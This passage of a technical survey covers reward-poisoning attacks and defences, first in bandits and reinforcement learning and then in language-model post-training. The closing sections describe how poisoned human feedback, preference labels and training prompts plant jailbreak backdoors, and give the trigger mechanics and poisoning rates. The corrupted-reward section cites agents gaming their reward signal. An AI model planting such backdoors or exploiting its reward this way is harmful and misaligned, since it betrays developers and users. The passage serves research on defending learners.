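Now suppose an attacker deletes every click on the better article and adds a click whenever a reader ignores the worse one. After 73 showings of each, the averages are 0 and 1 and the margin is just under 1, so the learner drops the better article for good. The attacker has changed about 95 results, and the site loses nearly 300,000 clicks over the run.

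The defence widens each article's confidence interval by C/N, which changes the margin to

2(√(L / N) + C / N)

With C = 100, the margin after 73 showings is about 3.7. The averages cannot differ by more than 1, so the learner keeps both articles. The attacker has used up almost all of its budget, and genuine clicks now dilute the false ones. After about 2,370 showings of each, the better article leads by 0.26, which matches the margin by then, and the learner drops the worse article. The site has lost about 710 clicks.

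Lykouris and colleagues analysed this method for the corruption model. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, proved that it also works in the attack model, with regret on the order of

(sum over the worse arms of log T / gap) + KC

The second term does not depend on the gaps. When an arm's gap is small, the learner needs more trials, roughly C/gap, before C/N becomes negligible, but each trial adds only the gap to the loss. The extra loss per arm is therefore about C.

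This guarantee requires C to be at least as large as the real attack. If the attack is larger than C, the learner may drop the best arm and never recover. Overestimating C makes the learner lose more clicks. In the example with C = 100 and no attacker, the learner needs about 1,910 showings of each article and loses about 570 clicks, more than twice as many as without the defence.

*Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Xu, Wang and Singh, 2024) applies the same idea to Thompson sampling. Before each draw, the learner shifts the distribution of an arm tried n times upwards by C/(n + 1), where C is the attack budget. With C = 100, an arm with 99 trials gets a bonus of 1, and an arm with 999 trials gets 0.1. An attacker within that budget therefore can't make the learner give up on the best arm too early. With K arms and T rounds, expected regret is at most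 on the order of √(KT ln K) + KC. If C is unknown, the learner can use √(T ln K / K) in its place, which is about 590 for two arms and a million rounds, but it then has no useful guarantee against a larger attack.

Xu and colleagues consider the attack model more realistic than the corruption model, because a malicious user sees a recommendation before responding to it. But the user can't choose what the site recommends. If the site chooses at random, the user may have to visit many times before the right article appears, so random choice makes the attack harder when the number of visits is limited.

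Exp3-style learners can also withstand attacks in the attack model if they are given the budget. Di and Gu report a 2020 result by Yang and colleagues that limits regret to about √(KT log K) + KC log T. Di and Gu's own algorithm does the same for linear bandits with d features per arm. It limits how much any single reward can change the estimates, however unlikely the arm was to be chosen. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret is at most √(dT log K) + dC, and no algorithm can improve the dC term by more than such factors.

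### How much the adversary gains by seeing the choice

Wang and colleagues proved that the attack model is strictly harder to defend against than the corruption model. When the learner knows the budget, an attacker can force an extra loss on the order of KC, where K is the number of arms, while corruption adds only about C′. With the same budget, an adversary who sees the learner's choice first can therefore do roughly K times as much damage.

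Their proof uses a simple attack. Suppose one of ten arms always pays 0.5, the others pay nothing, and the attacker has a budget of 100. Whenever the learner picks the good arm, the attacker changes the reward to zero, which it can do 200 times. However the learner divides its first 1,000 rounds, at least five arms get no more than 200 trials each. If the good arm is one of those five, the learner has seen only zeros and has lost at least 400 units of reward. In the corruption model, an adversary facing a learner that chooses at random would have to set the good arm's reward to zero in every round. Its budget would run out after 200 rounds, and the learner would have lost at most 100 units by then.

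The difference is larger when the learner doesn't know the budget. BARBAR's random draws no longer help in the attack model, so Wang and colleagues use elimination in phases. The learner doubles the length of each phase and halves the budget it assumes, so it is most cautious early on, when it has little data. It may wrongly drop the best arm in a later phase, but an arm almost as good then remains. Regret is at most about √(KT) + KC².

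Ignoring K and logarithmic factors, an attack of 100 units in a million rounds gives a regret limit of about 11,000. An attack of 1,000 units gives a limit of a million, which is no guarantee. Wang and colleagues conclude that under the attack model, a budget on the order of √T is enough to make this learner's regret linear in T, while the corruption model requires a budget on the order of T.

### Why efficient learners are cheap to mislead

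Other algorithms share the weakness at √T. Wang and colleagues state a theorem, adapted from earlier work, that if a learner's regret without an attack is R_T, some attack with a budget on the order of R_T can make its regret grow linearly. Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020) proved a version with explicit constants in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*. For any algorithm with two arms whose regret without an attack stays below some R ≤ T/16, there is a problem on which an attack with a budget of 2R produces linear regret.

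As with attacks that lower a rival's rewards, the reason is that an efficient learner rarely tries an arm that looks worse, so the attacker has few rewards to falsify. An attacker would have to falsify more to deceive a learner that explored more, but that learner would also lose more when nobody was attacking.

The table shows the scale for a million rounds, leaving constants aside:

| Regret without an attack | Budget sufficient for linear regret | Average change per round |
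|---|---|---|
| log T | about 14 | 0.000014 |
| √T | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| T^(2/3) | 10,000 | 0.01 |

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, proved that an attacker's budget against UCB must grow at least as fast as log T, where T is the number of rounds, if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Whatever rewards it sees, UCB tries every arm at least ln(T/2) times in a sufficiently long run, or about 13 times in a million rounds. The attack on UCB that altered a single reward worked only because nothing limited the size of the change.

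The theorem applies even to a learner that knows the budget. The learner with widened intervals withstands C units of false data, but it loses on the order of C even when there is no attack. Bogunovic and colleagues also used the theorem to show that a learner that doesn't know the budget must incur a penalty of roughly C² if its regret is near √T without an attack.

A learner can get more protection by accepting higher ordinary regret. Wang and colleagues describe a method that runs many copies of an elimination algorithm, each assuming a different attack budget, and learns which copy to follow. Ignoring K and logarithmic factors, one version has expected regret of at most √C · T^(2/3). For an attack of 1,000 units in a million rounds, this bound is about 316,000, while the phased method has no guarantee. When C is only 1, however, the bound is about 10,000, compared with about 1,000 for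 the phased method.

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) gives some experimental evidence of this trade-off. A neural network trained to act as a bandit learner had an average regret of 12.1 in clean runs and 60.2 against an adaptive attacker. After training against such attackers, its average regret under attack fell to 21.5, but its average in clean runs rose to 16.7. With ten repetitions, the uncertainty on that last figure was about 5 either way, so the true increase in clean runs may be smaller than the measured 4.6.

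### Checking rewards against a trusted source

All these limits apply when the learner has only the rewards the attacker lets it see. Rangi and colleagues let the learner pay, in any round, to see the true reward through an audit or a secure connection. For example, a restaurant site might check a rating against a confirmed booking.

Their simplest defence explores, checking every reward, until it has identified the best arm with high confidence, then plays only that arm and ignores all later feedback. Because the learner uses only checked rewards, its expected regret stays on the order of log T however much the attacker falsifies the rest. The expected number of checks grows as the sum of log T / gap² over the worse arms. For two articles with a gap of 0.3 and a million rounds, this is about 150 checks, leaving constants aside. Rangi and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can restore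 logarithmic regret if its number of checks grows more slowly than log T.

The number of checks depends on the gap, which the learner doesn't know in advance. If the learner can make only B checks and the attacker has no limit, its regret on some problem is at least on the order of T√(K/B). With two arms, a million rounds and 10,000 checks, this is about 14,000. This happens when the gap is about 0.014, which is too small for 10,000 checks to detect reliably but adds up over a million rounds.

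In the corruption model, a limited number of checks can still limit the damage. Rangi and colleagues added B checks to BARBAR and limited the loss due to corruption over T rounds to the smaller of C′ and T/√B, ignoring K and logarithmic factors. With 10,000 checks in a million rounds, that loss is at most about 10,000, even if the adversary corrupts everything else. They left open how to use a limited number of checks efficiently against an attacker who sees the learner's choices and has an unknown budget.

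### Adversaries that respond to the whole history

In most of the cases so far, the arms keep their true average rewards and the adversary falsifies the evidence about them. An adversary may instead set the rewards based on everything the learner has done. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) showed that ordinary regret is then a poor measure of success.

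Ordinary regret compares the learner's reward with what another arm would have given in the same rounds, holding the learner's actual history fixed. But if the learner had played the other arm from the start, the adversary would have seen a different history and might have set different rewards. Suppose one action makes the adversary set every arm's reward to zero in the next round. A learner that always repeats this action has almost no regret even though it gets almost no reward, because every arm gives zero after the first round.

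Arora and colleagues therefore defined policy regret as the reward the learner would have earned by playing the best single arm in every round, with the adversary reacting to those plays, minus the reward it actually earned. Against an oblivious adversary, policy regret equals ordinary regret.

No bandit algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an adversary with unlimited memory. The proof needs only an adversary that remembers the learner's first move. Let y be an arm that the learner plays first with some probability p above zero. The adversary sets every arm's reward to 0 in all later rounds if the learner starts with y, and to 1 if it starts with any other arm. A learner that always played another arm would receive 1 in every later round, so the policy regret is at least p(T − 1). If the learner picks its first arm by a coin toss between two, it loses about 500,000 units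 of reward on average over a million rounds. Its ordinary regret after the first round is still zero, because all the arms give the same reward.

Randomness doesn't remove the problem, because the adversary can wait to see the learner's first move, and the learner can't take it back. In another example, the adversary needs to know only Exp3's probabilities. It copies Exp3's calculations and sets each arm's loss equal to that arm's current probability. Any arm that Exp3 starts to favour becomes worse, so Exp3 drifts towards choosing evenly. With two arms, Exp3 loses about half a unit per round, while a player who stuck to one arm would lose less and less each round.

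Learning becomes possible again if the adversary's memory is limited, so that each reward depends only on the current action and the previous m. A fee for switching actions is an example with m = 1. Arora and colleagues divide play into blocks of τ rounds. The learner draws one action for each block, plays it throughout, and treats the average reward as a single observation. After the first m rounds of a block, the rewards are the same as if the learner had always played that action.

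Longer blocks make these transitions a smaller share of the run but leave the learner with fewer observations. If the original algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret is at most

τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

For an algorithm such as Exp3, with R(J) close to √J, the best block length is about T^(1/3), and policy regret grows as T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, over a million rounds the blocks are 100 rounds long and policy regret is about 10,000 · (m + 1). The learner doesn't need to know the adversary's memory m, but the guarantee applies only if the blocks are longer than m.

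## Reward poisoning in reinforcement learning

In a bandit, a false reward changes what the learner believes about an arm, but the learner can still pick any arm in the next round. In reinforcement learning, a false reward can also change which states the agent visits and therefore what it observes later. This can make an attack easier, because an agent that turns back early may not reach the evidence that would correct its beliefs, or harder, because an action that seems to give no reward may still lead to states with high rewards.

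### A corridor with a reward at the end

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses a corridor of five rooms as its running example. In a simplified version, an agent starts in room 1 and can move left or right. If it moves left in room 1, it walks into a wall. Entering room 5 gives a reward of 1 and sends the agent back to the start, and every other move gives no reward.

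The agent uses Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each room. After a move, it replaces that move's estimate with

(1 − α) · old estimate + α · (reward + γ · best estimate in the next room)

where α sets how fast the agent learns and γ is the discount factor. Suppose that both are 0.9, that all estimates start at 0, and that the agent is epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 and breaks ties at random.

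An attacker now falsifies just four rewards, changing the reward to −1 the first time the agent moves right from each room. The estimate for moving right falls to −0.9, while the estimate for moving left stays at 0. The attacker then stops interfering. When the agent next moves right from room 1 by chance, it receives the true reward of 0, and the estimate rises to −0.09. More trials bring it closer to 0 but never above it, so moving left still looks better. Only the true reward for entering room 5 can correct the table.

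To get back there, the agent has to cross four rooms in which it prefers to go left. It moves right only when it explores and randomly picks that direction, which happens on one step in twenty. The return takes about 153,000 steps on average, compared with fewer than five for an agent that has learned the way. With a sixth room and a fifth false reward, the average would be about 2.9 million steps. An agent that sought out rarely tried actions would usually get back much sooner, so the damage depends heavily on how the agent explores.

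### Making a target policy look best

The attacker usually has a target policy, which specifies an action for every state that matters to the attack. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who knows the whole environment and can change either the rewards or the transitions (the probabilities that an action leads to each next state). The agent tries to maximize its average reward per step, so the attacker wants the target policy to beat every other policy on that measure by a chosen margin.

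With ten states and three actions, there are 59,048 policies other than the target. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker needs to check only the 20 that differ from the target in a single state. If the target beats each of these by the margin, it also beats all the rest.

This also shows how large the changes need to be. Suppose switching to another action in one state would raise the agent's average reward by 0.02 per step, and the agent would then spend a tenth of its time in that state. Lowering that action's reward by 0.2 cancels the advantage, because the average falls by only a tenth of the cut. The attacker must subtract slightly more to create the margin. If rewards have no limits, the attacker can make any target policy look best in this way.

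Attacking through transitions is harder than attacking through rewards, and sometimes impossible. If the target policy's actions give a reward of 0 in every state and all other actions give 1, no change to the transitions can make the target policy look best. But some attackers may have easier access to transitions than to rewards. Rakhsha and colleagues give the example of a company that uses a learning agent to manage its inventory, where supply and demand determine the next state.

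### Attackers who watch the agent learn

In the corridor from Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the agent receives a reward of −0.1 for each move and 1 for reaching room 5. The attacker wants the agent to walk into the wall whenever it is in room 1. The attacker knows the environment, sees the agent's table, and can change each reward by at most Δ.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the true value of moving right from room 1 is about 0.14 higher than that of walking into the wall. False rewards can shift an estimate by at most Δ/(1 − γ) in the long run, which is 10Δ here. The attacker can lower one estimate by 10Δ and raise the other by 10Δ, so reversing the agent's preference requires 20Δ to exceed the 0.14 gap. If Δ is below about 0.0069, the agent ends up with the right policy whatever the attacker does, provided its learning rate shrinks suitably over time.

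Zhang and colleagues also proved that an attack succeeds if the limit is above 0.132. Attacks in their simulations still worked at 0.1, so 0.132 is not the exact boundary. They suggest designing rewards so that the best action is clearly better than the others, which forces an attacker to falsify the rewards more.

A non-adaptive attacker changes each reward by an amount that depends only on the agent's state, its action and the next state. An adaptive attacker also uses the agent's current estimates. In runs of 100,000 steps, the agent's policy differed from the target policy for an average of 9,430 steps under a non-adaptive attack that could change each reward by at most 0.2. The average was 30.4 steps under an adaptive attack with a limit of 1, and 13 steps when a second learning algorithm refined the adaptive attack.

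The two limits differ, but a higher limit helped the non-adaptive attacks only slightly. The main difference between the attacks is that a non-adaptive attacker has to wait for the agent to reach, by chance, each state where its behaviour must change. Under epsilon-greedy exploration, this wait can grow exponentially with the number of states, as in the corridor with a sixth room. An adaptive attacker can reward the agent for moving towards one of these states, change its behaviour there, and then lead it to the next. The time needed then grows only polynomially, if the attacker cares about few states and can change the rewards by enough.

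With a limit of 0.1, the adaptive attacks did no better than the non-adaptive ones. Zhang and colleagues measured how long the agent took to adopt the target policy, while the figures for bandits measure the total change to the rewards, so the two can't be compared.

The attacker can have an exploration problem too. When Zhang and colleagues let a standard deep-learning algorithm search for an attack from scratch, it never found one that achieved all the target actions in any of their four tests. They suspect that its random trials seldom led the agent to the few states that mattered. The algorithm did well when it started from their hand-designed attack.

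### Attackers who have to learn the environment

Few real attackers would have a complete model of the environment. In *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021) considered an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the environment or the learning algorithm. In their setting, agents learn the same task one after another, as virtual assistants might. The attacker sees each agent's states, actions and true rewards, and decides what reward the agent receives.

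The attacker first uses the agents to gather data. It replaces every reward with the result of a fair coin toss, which makes all policies equally good. An agent that can detect small differences between policies can't neglect any action in any state, because that action might be slightly better than the rest. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that any sufficiently reliable learner will therefore try every action in every state many times. The attacker learns how the environment works by observing these trials.

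The attacker then works out which environments are consistent with the data and chooses penalties that would make the target policy look best in all of them. It doesn't change the rewards for the actions the target policy takes. With enough agents, the average attack cost per step comes close to that of an attacker who knew the environment from the start. The attacker uses the early agents to gather data, so the method doesn't suit an attacker with only one agent to mislead.

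Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that an attacker can mislead a single agent without learning the transitions. If rewards are unbounded, the attacker can penalize each unwanted action enough to outweigh any later rewards. Against an agent whose regret grows as √T over T episodes, the total change to the rewards also grows roughly as √T.

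Agents that use neural networks are also vulnerable. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested attacks that use no knowledge of the algorithm or the environment's dynamics. The attacks changed rewards in a small fraction of training steps and made several widely used algorithms learn poor policies in simulated control tasks. The attacker only had to make the agent perform badly, which is a looser goal than imposing a particular policy.

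### When rewards have upper and lower limits

In many systems, rewards must lie within a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. Rangi and colleagues proved that, under this limit, an attacker who can change only rewards may be unable to impose a policy. They assume that the attacker never changes the reward for a target action, because doing so would make the total manipulation grow in proportion to T, as it does when an attacker raises the target arm's rewards in a bandit problem.

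The counterexample has two rooms and episodes of two steps. The agent gets a reward of 0.25 for staying in room 1, 0.6 for staying in room 2, and 1 for moving between the rooms. The attacker wants the agent to always stay in its current room.

From room 1, the target policy earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The agent could instead move to room 2 and stay there. The attacker can cut the reward for that move only to 0, and staying in room 2 is a target action, so its reward of 0.6 remains. The agent therefore still sees a total of 0.6 for moving and 0.5 for staying in room 1. The attack would work if the attacker could report a reward below −0.1 for the move.

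An attacker that can change only actions fails here too. If it intercepts the command to move and makes the agent stay, the agent earns 0.25 in each step, the same as if the agent had chosen to stay. If the attacker lets the move go ahead, the agent earns 1.6.

The attacker succeeds by changing both the action and the reward. When the agent tries to move, the attacker makes it stay and reports a reward of 0. Trying to move now appears to earn 0 + 0.25, which is less than 0.5. Rangi and colleagues proved that this combination works for any target policy when every action has a positive average reward, even if the attacker doesn't know the environment. Against an agent with regret near √T, the number of changed actions and the total change to rewards both grow roughly as √T. An attack can't work on every such agent if the combined total of these changes grows more slowly, because an existing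 robust algorithm would withstand it.

### Attack and defence as planning problems

An attacker might also change the agent's observations or the state of the environment. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a single method for finding the best attack with any combination of these powers. The method applies to an agent that follows a fixed policy, not one that is still learning.

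An attacker can intervene at four points in each step: when the environment enters a state, when the victim agent observes it, when the victim acts, and when the victim receives a reward. At each point, the attacker's own state is what has happened so far in that step, and its actions are the changes it can make without detection. The attacker therefore faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in a larger environment that includes the victim. Its reward might be the victim's loss, or 1 each time the victim takes a target action. Standard algorithms can solve this problem in time that grows polynomially with the size of the original environment and the victim's policy.

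Defending an agent is harder than attacking it. A defence designed against one known attack may fail against the next, so McMahan and colleagues have the agent choose its policy assuming that the attacker will find the best response to it. They show that finding even an approximately optimal policy is NP-hard when the attacker can falsify observations, so there is probably no efficient general method. If the attacker can't falsify observations, the agent can efficiently compute the best defence among policies that depend only on the current situation.

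### A test for which targets an attacker can impose cheaply

The example with two rooms shows that an attacker cannot make the agent learn some target policies. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for recognizing such policies in linear MDPs. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of states, actions, rewards and transitions. In a linear MDP, d features describe each action in each state. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these features, as in a linear bandit, and the transition probabilities depend on them similarly.

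In a linear model, every action's expected reward is calculated from the same weights, which limits the estimates an attacker can produce. Suppose a recommender describes articles by how much they are about sport and politics, and an attacker wants to promote an article that is half of each over one that is all sport and one that is all politics. The mixed article's expected reward is always the average of the other two. False rewards that fit the model therefore can't make it look better than both, and can at best make all three tie.

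The test generalizes this reasoning to sequences of actions. It searches for a false set of reward weights that makes the target policy look best by the largest possible gap, subject to three conditions:

- In every state that the target policy can reach, the target action's value must exceed the value of every other action by at least the gap. These values include later rewards.
- The rewards for target actions in those states must keep their true values.
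- The weights at each step must stay within a fixed size, √d.

This is a convex optimization problem, which standard software can solve efficiently when the numbers of states and actions are finite. The attacker can impose the target with a total change to rewards that grows more slowly than the number of episodes, T, if and only if the largest gap is above zero.

With a positive gap, the attacker needs to change few rewards, for much the same reason that lowering rivals' rewards takes few changes in a bandit. Whenever the agent departs from the target policy, the attacker reports the reward that the false weights imply. When the agent follows the target, the true reward already agrees with the false weights, so the attacker changes nothing. Each departure therefore appears to lose the agent at least the gap. If the agent's regret is 1,000 and the gap is 0.1, it can depart at most 10,000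 times, regardless of the number of episodes. An agent whose regret grows more slowly than T will therefore follow the target in nearly every episode.

If the gap is negative, even a standard learner can resist. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove this for LSVI-UCB, an algorithm that estimates action values by linear regression, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and has no defence against false data. If an attack that corrupted little of its data made it follow the target in nearly every episode, it would have so much mostly true data about the target's actions that its estimates for them would be almost exact. Since it keeps choosing those actions, its estimates for the alternatives could not be higher. Those estimates would then be a solution of the convex program with a gap of at least zero, which contradicts the negative gap.

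A gap of exactly zero also counts as resistant, because the attacker can at best produce a tie. In the two-room example, the gap is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1.

When the gap is non-positive, the theorem guarantees only that LSVI-UCB resists attacks that change the rewards little in total. Another efficient learner might still be vulnerable. A target counts as attackable only if the attacker can impose it on every efficient learner, meaning one whose regret grows more slowly than T, so one resistant learner is enough to make the target unattackable.

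Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also use a strict definition of success, which they call "pointwise". The target action must look strictly best at every step and in every state that the target policy can reach. An attacker who would accept a slightly different policy, or who only wants the agent to do badly, may succeed where the test predicts failure. The researchers extend the test to sets of similar policies, but only when all the policies in a set reach the same states. Otherwise, the attacker has to test each policy separately.

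### How well the test predicted attacks in simulations

Most realistic tasks are not linear, so to apply the test to three simulated control tasks, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used a neural network to learn an approximately linear representation of each, then solved the convex program for that representation. The attacker wanted a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah to run backwards, a car to climb the wrong hill, and a pendulum to stay at a right angle instead of upright.

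They collected 100 environments that the test classified as vulnerable and 100 that it classified as robust, and ran attacks for up to 20,000 episodes. For each attack, they checked whether the total change to the rewards levelled off over time and whether the agent's policy approached the target. The table shows how often each result matched the prediction.

| Task | Called vulnerable: changes levelled off | Called vulnerable: target reached | Called robust: changes did not level off | Called robust: target not reached |
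|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Mountain car | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The test was more reliable at predicting success than failure. Between 7% and 12% of the attacks on environments it called robust still reached the target. The measure of success may also have missed some successful attacks, because it compares the weights of two neural networks, and networks with different weights can choose the same actions.

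Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues say that their guarantee for a task's linear representation may not extend to the original task. The learned representation varied from run to run, and the same task could be classified as vulnerable in one run and robust in another. A designer therefore can't use the test to certify that a task such as Half-Cheetah is safe.

They also designed an attack for an attacker who doesn't know the environment. Its cost grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T episodes, or about 32,000 units for a million episodes, ignoring constants. It requires several technical conditions, including enough exploration and an optimistic learner. If the attack's calculation yields no positive gap, that rules out only this attack with the available data, and another design might still work.

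### Rewards that are wrong without an attacker

A reward signal can also be wrong because of a faulty sensor or a badly written rule. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that collected points by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, but lost every race. The paper also describes a hypothetical household robot that finds it can get the maximum reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor.

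In one model, each state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and the two differ in some states. The model sets no attack budget. A broken sensor gives a false reading every time the agent visits an affected state, so the total error can grow for as long as the agent stays there. Defences that assume the total amount of false data is small therefore don't help.

No agent can be guaranteed to do well without some assumption about which rewards are wrong. Everitt and colleagues prove this by pairing each possible environment with a mirror image in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r, while the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves identically in both. If it earns an average of 0.9 per step in one, it earns 0.1 in the other. So any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

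An agent can still fail under milder conditions, where only a few states have wrong rewards, the agent can move around freely, and many states have high true rewards. If it seeks the highest observed reward, it may settle in a state where a broken sensor gives the highest reading. With 100 states in which the reward might be wrong, its average loss can be as high as 0.99 per step. An agent that knows about the problem and tries to infer the true rewards can do just as badly, because it has no data to identify the faulty states.

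Everitt and colleagues say this happens because the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. If the sensor fails in the shower, all the evidence about the shower comes from the failing sensor. They therefore propose giving the agent feedback about states it is not in. A person in another room might tell the robot that standing in the shower is useless, or the robot might learn this from watching people or from stories.

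Suppose that at most q states distort the feedback an agent receives in them. If the agent can learn about a given state's reward from more than 2q states, most of the reports must be right. With one faulty state, for example, three reporting states are enough. A single state known to be reliable is also enough. Everitt and colleagues prove that if every state meets one of these conditions, the agent can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time. The proof assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it gets the report. If a person giving feedback is mistaken about a state's reward, the agent will get the same wrong report everywhere, and a majority vote won't help.

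Where such feedback isn't available, an agent can choose at random among many states with high observed rewards instead of going to the one with the highest, a method called quantilisation. Suppose 100 rooms look good and the sensor is broken in five of them, which also have the highest readings. An agent that seeks the maximum always ends up in one of those five, while one that picks a room at random and stays there has only a 5% chance of doing so. Everitt and colleagues find that this can help when states with high rewards greatly outnumber states with wrong rewards. As with random choice in the corruption model, this works because the faults are in place before the agent chooses.

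## Poisoned feedback in language-model training

Language models also learn by trial and error during reinforcement learning. A model writes several answers to the same prompt, a person or a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The model explores through its random choice of tokens, which makes the answers differ. An attacker can try to influence the scores or which answers the model tries.

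### Why equal scores teach nothing

A popular training algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which compares each answer with the others in its group. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give the formula for an answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers the answer's probability:

advantage = (answer's score − group's mean score) / (standard deviation of the group's scores + a tiny constant)

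The constant only prevents division by zero. Suppose a model writes four answers to a maths problem, and a program scores each correct answer 1 and each wrong answer 0. If only one answer is correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

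If all four answers are correct, the mean is 1 and every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero if all four are wrong. The scores are accurate, but the model learns nothing from them. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward-dependent part of the update is then exactly zero. The only part that can remain is the penalty that some versions of GRPO apply for moving away from an earlier version of the model.

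If each of the four answers in a group is correct with probability p, all four get the same score with probability p⁴ + (1 − p)⁴. This is 12.5% when p is 0.5, but about 81% when p is 0.05 or 0.95. At the worst point in a training run described in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), 85% of groups gave no learning signal. The problem occurred in 28% to 45% of the training batches studied by He and colleagues.

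Their remedy shows how much an answer's advantage depends on the rest of its group. When all the scores in a group are equal, they add made-up scores that belong to no answer. With four correct answers and one made-up score of 0.5, the mean falls to 0.9 and each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.5. The remedy raised accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points. It changes the advantages without changing the model's answers or their real scores, and an attacker who can add answers to a group can also change the advantages.

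### Flipping the labels on stored comparisons

Many qualities of an answer, such as politeness, are hard to check with a program. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person sees two answers to a prompt and picks the better one. The developer usually trains a reward model to predict these choices, then uses it to score the language model's new answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on a stored set of comparisons. The language model writes no answers during this training, so an attacker who switches which answer is marked as better falsifies the results of past trials but doesn't affect exploration.

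Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied an attacker who can swap the preferred and rejected answers in comparisons but can't add new comparisons. Their theory covers log-linear models, in which an answer's probability depends on a weighted sum of its features. Suppose the model gives probability q to the recorded preference. The comparison then pushes the weights towards the preferred answer's features with strength β(1 − q), where β is a constant in DPO. If the attacker flips the label, the comparison pushes in the opposite direction with strength βq. The flip therefore changes the push by β(1 − q) + βq = β, whatever the value of q, so the attacker can calculate the effect of every flip before training starts.

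To impose a target policy, the attacker needs a set of flips whose effects add up to a particular push on the weights. Each flip contributes at most 2β, so a push of size g takes at least g/(2β) flips, or 100 flips when β = 0.1 and g = 20. The directions of the flips also matter, because a hundred pushes of size 1 add up to 100 if they all point the same way, but only to 10 if they are at right angles to one another. Yang and colleagues use this to derive conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can reach the target.

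Finding the smallest successful set of label flips is computationally hard in general, but the researchers' two search methods worked in small tests. In one test, the researchers took 50 comparisons from a public dataset, chose seven flips, and defined the target as the policy those flips would produce. Both methods found the same seven. Because this setup guaranteed that a solution existed, the test doesn't show how many flips an attacker would need for a target chosen in advance. The attacker also has to know the data and the features, and be able to change any label, which suggests an insider or someone who has broken into the developer's storage.

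### Malicious annotators

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, considered an attacker with less access, an annotator who writes prompts and chooses between the model's answers. The annotator wants to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the model comply with harmful requests only when a prompt contains a secret trigger.

Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to corrupt the reward model. When the trigger was present, that model ranked the safer answer higher only 44% of the time, down from 75% before the poisoning. But the backdoor carried over reliably to the language model only when the attacker mislabelled about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 comparisons. If 100 annotators shared the work equally, five of them would have to collude.

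The attack is harder at this stage because the annotator can label only the stored answers, whereas during reinforcement learning the model writes new ones and the reward model scores them. The attack works mainly through false labels. It also affects exploration a little if the developer reuses the annotator's prompts in reinforcement learning, as the 5% figure assumes, because the model then practises on prompts that contain the trigger.

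Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, studied attackers who also poison supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples (about 90) produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. Reinforcement learning with honest feedback then reduced its success rate to nearly zero. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's comparisons had almost no effect on its own. Together, the two attacks produced a strong backdoor in the larger models, but not in the smallest, which had 1.7 billion parameters.

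This is probably because reinforcement learning can reward a harmful answer only if the model sometimes writes one. The false examples lead the model to write some harmful answers, and the false comparisons give those answers high scores. Training suppresses harmful answers if the comparisons are accurate, and the model seldom writes them if only the comparisons are false.

DPO was easier to poison. False comparisons alone gave a success rate of 92.8% when they made up 1.5% of the data. With 1% false comparisons and about 22 false examples in the earlier stage, the rate was 100%.

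The strongest results required the same trigger in both stages. When two attackers used different triggers in the version with a reward model, the first attacker's trigger had no measurable effect and the second's had almost none. Two attackers who poison different datasets without coordinating are therefore much less dangerous than one attacker who can poison both.

### Automatically checked answers

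GRPO often uses a program to check answers, for example by comparing a maths result with the known solution. Sanderson and colleagues note that this leaves no preference labels to poison. But an attacker may still be able to influence the prompts.

*Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can add prompts to the training data but can't alter the checking program. This access is plausible because developers often download public datasets. The attacker added 200 prompts to datasets of 8,000 to 13,000, or about 2% of the data. Across five models, the rate of harmful answers when the trigger was present rose from 9–25% to 60–76%. The effect stayed about the same when the researchers varied the amount of clean data but kept the number of poisoned prompts fixed.

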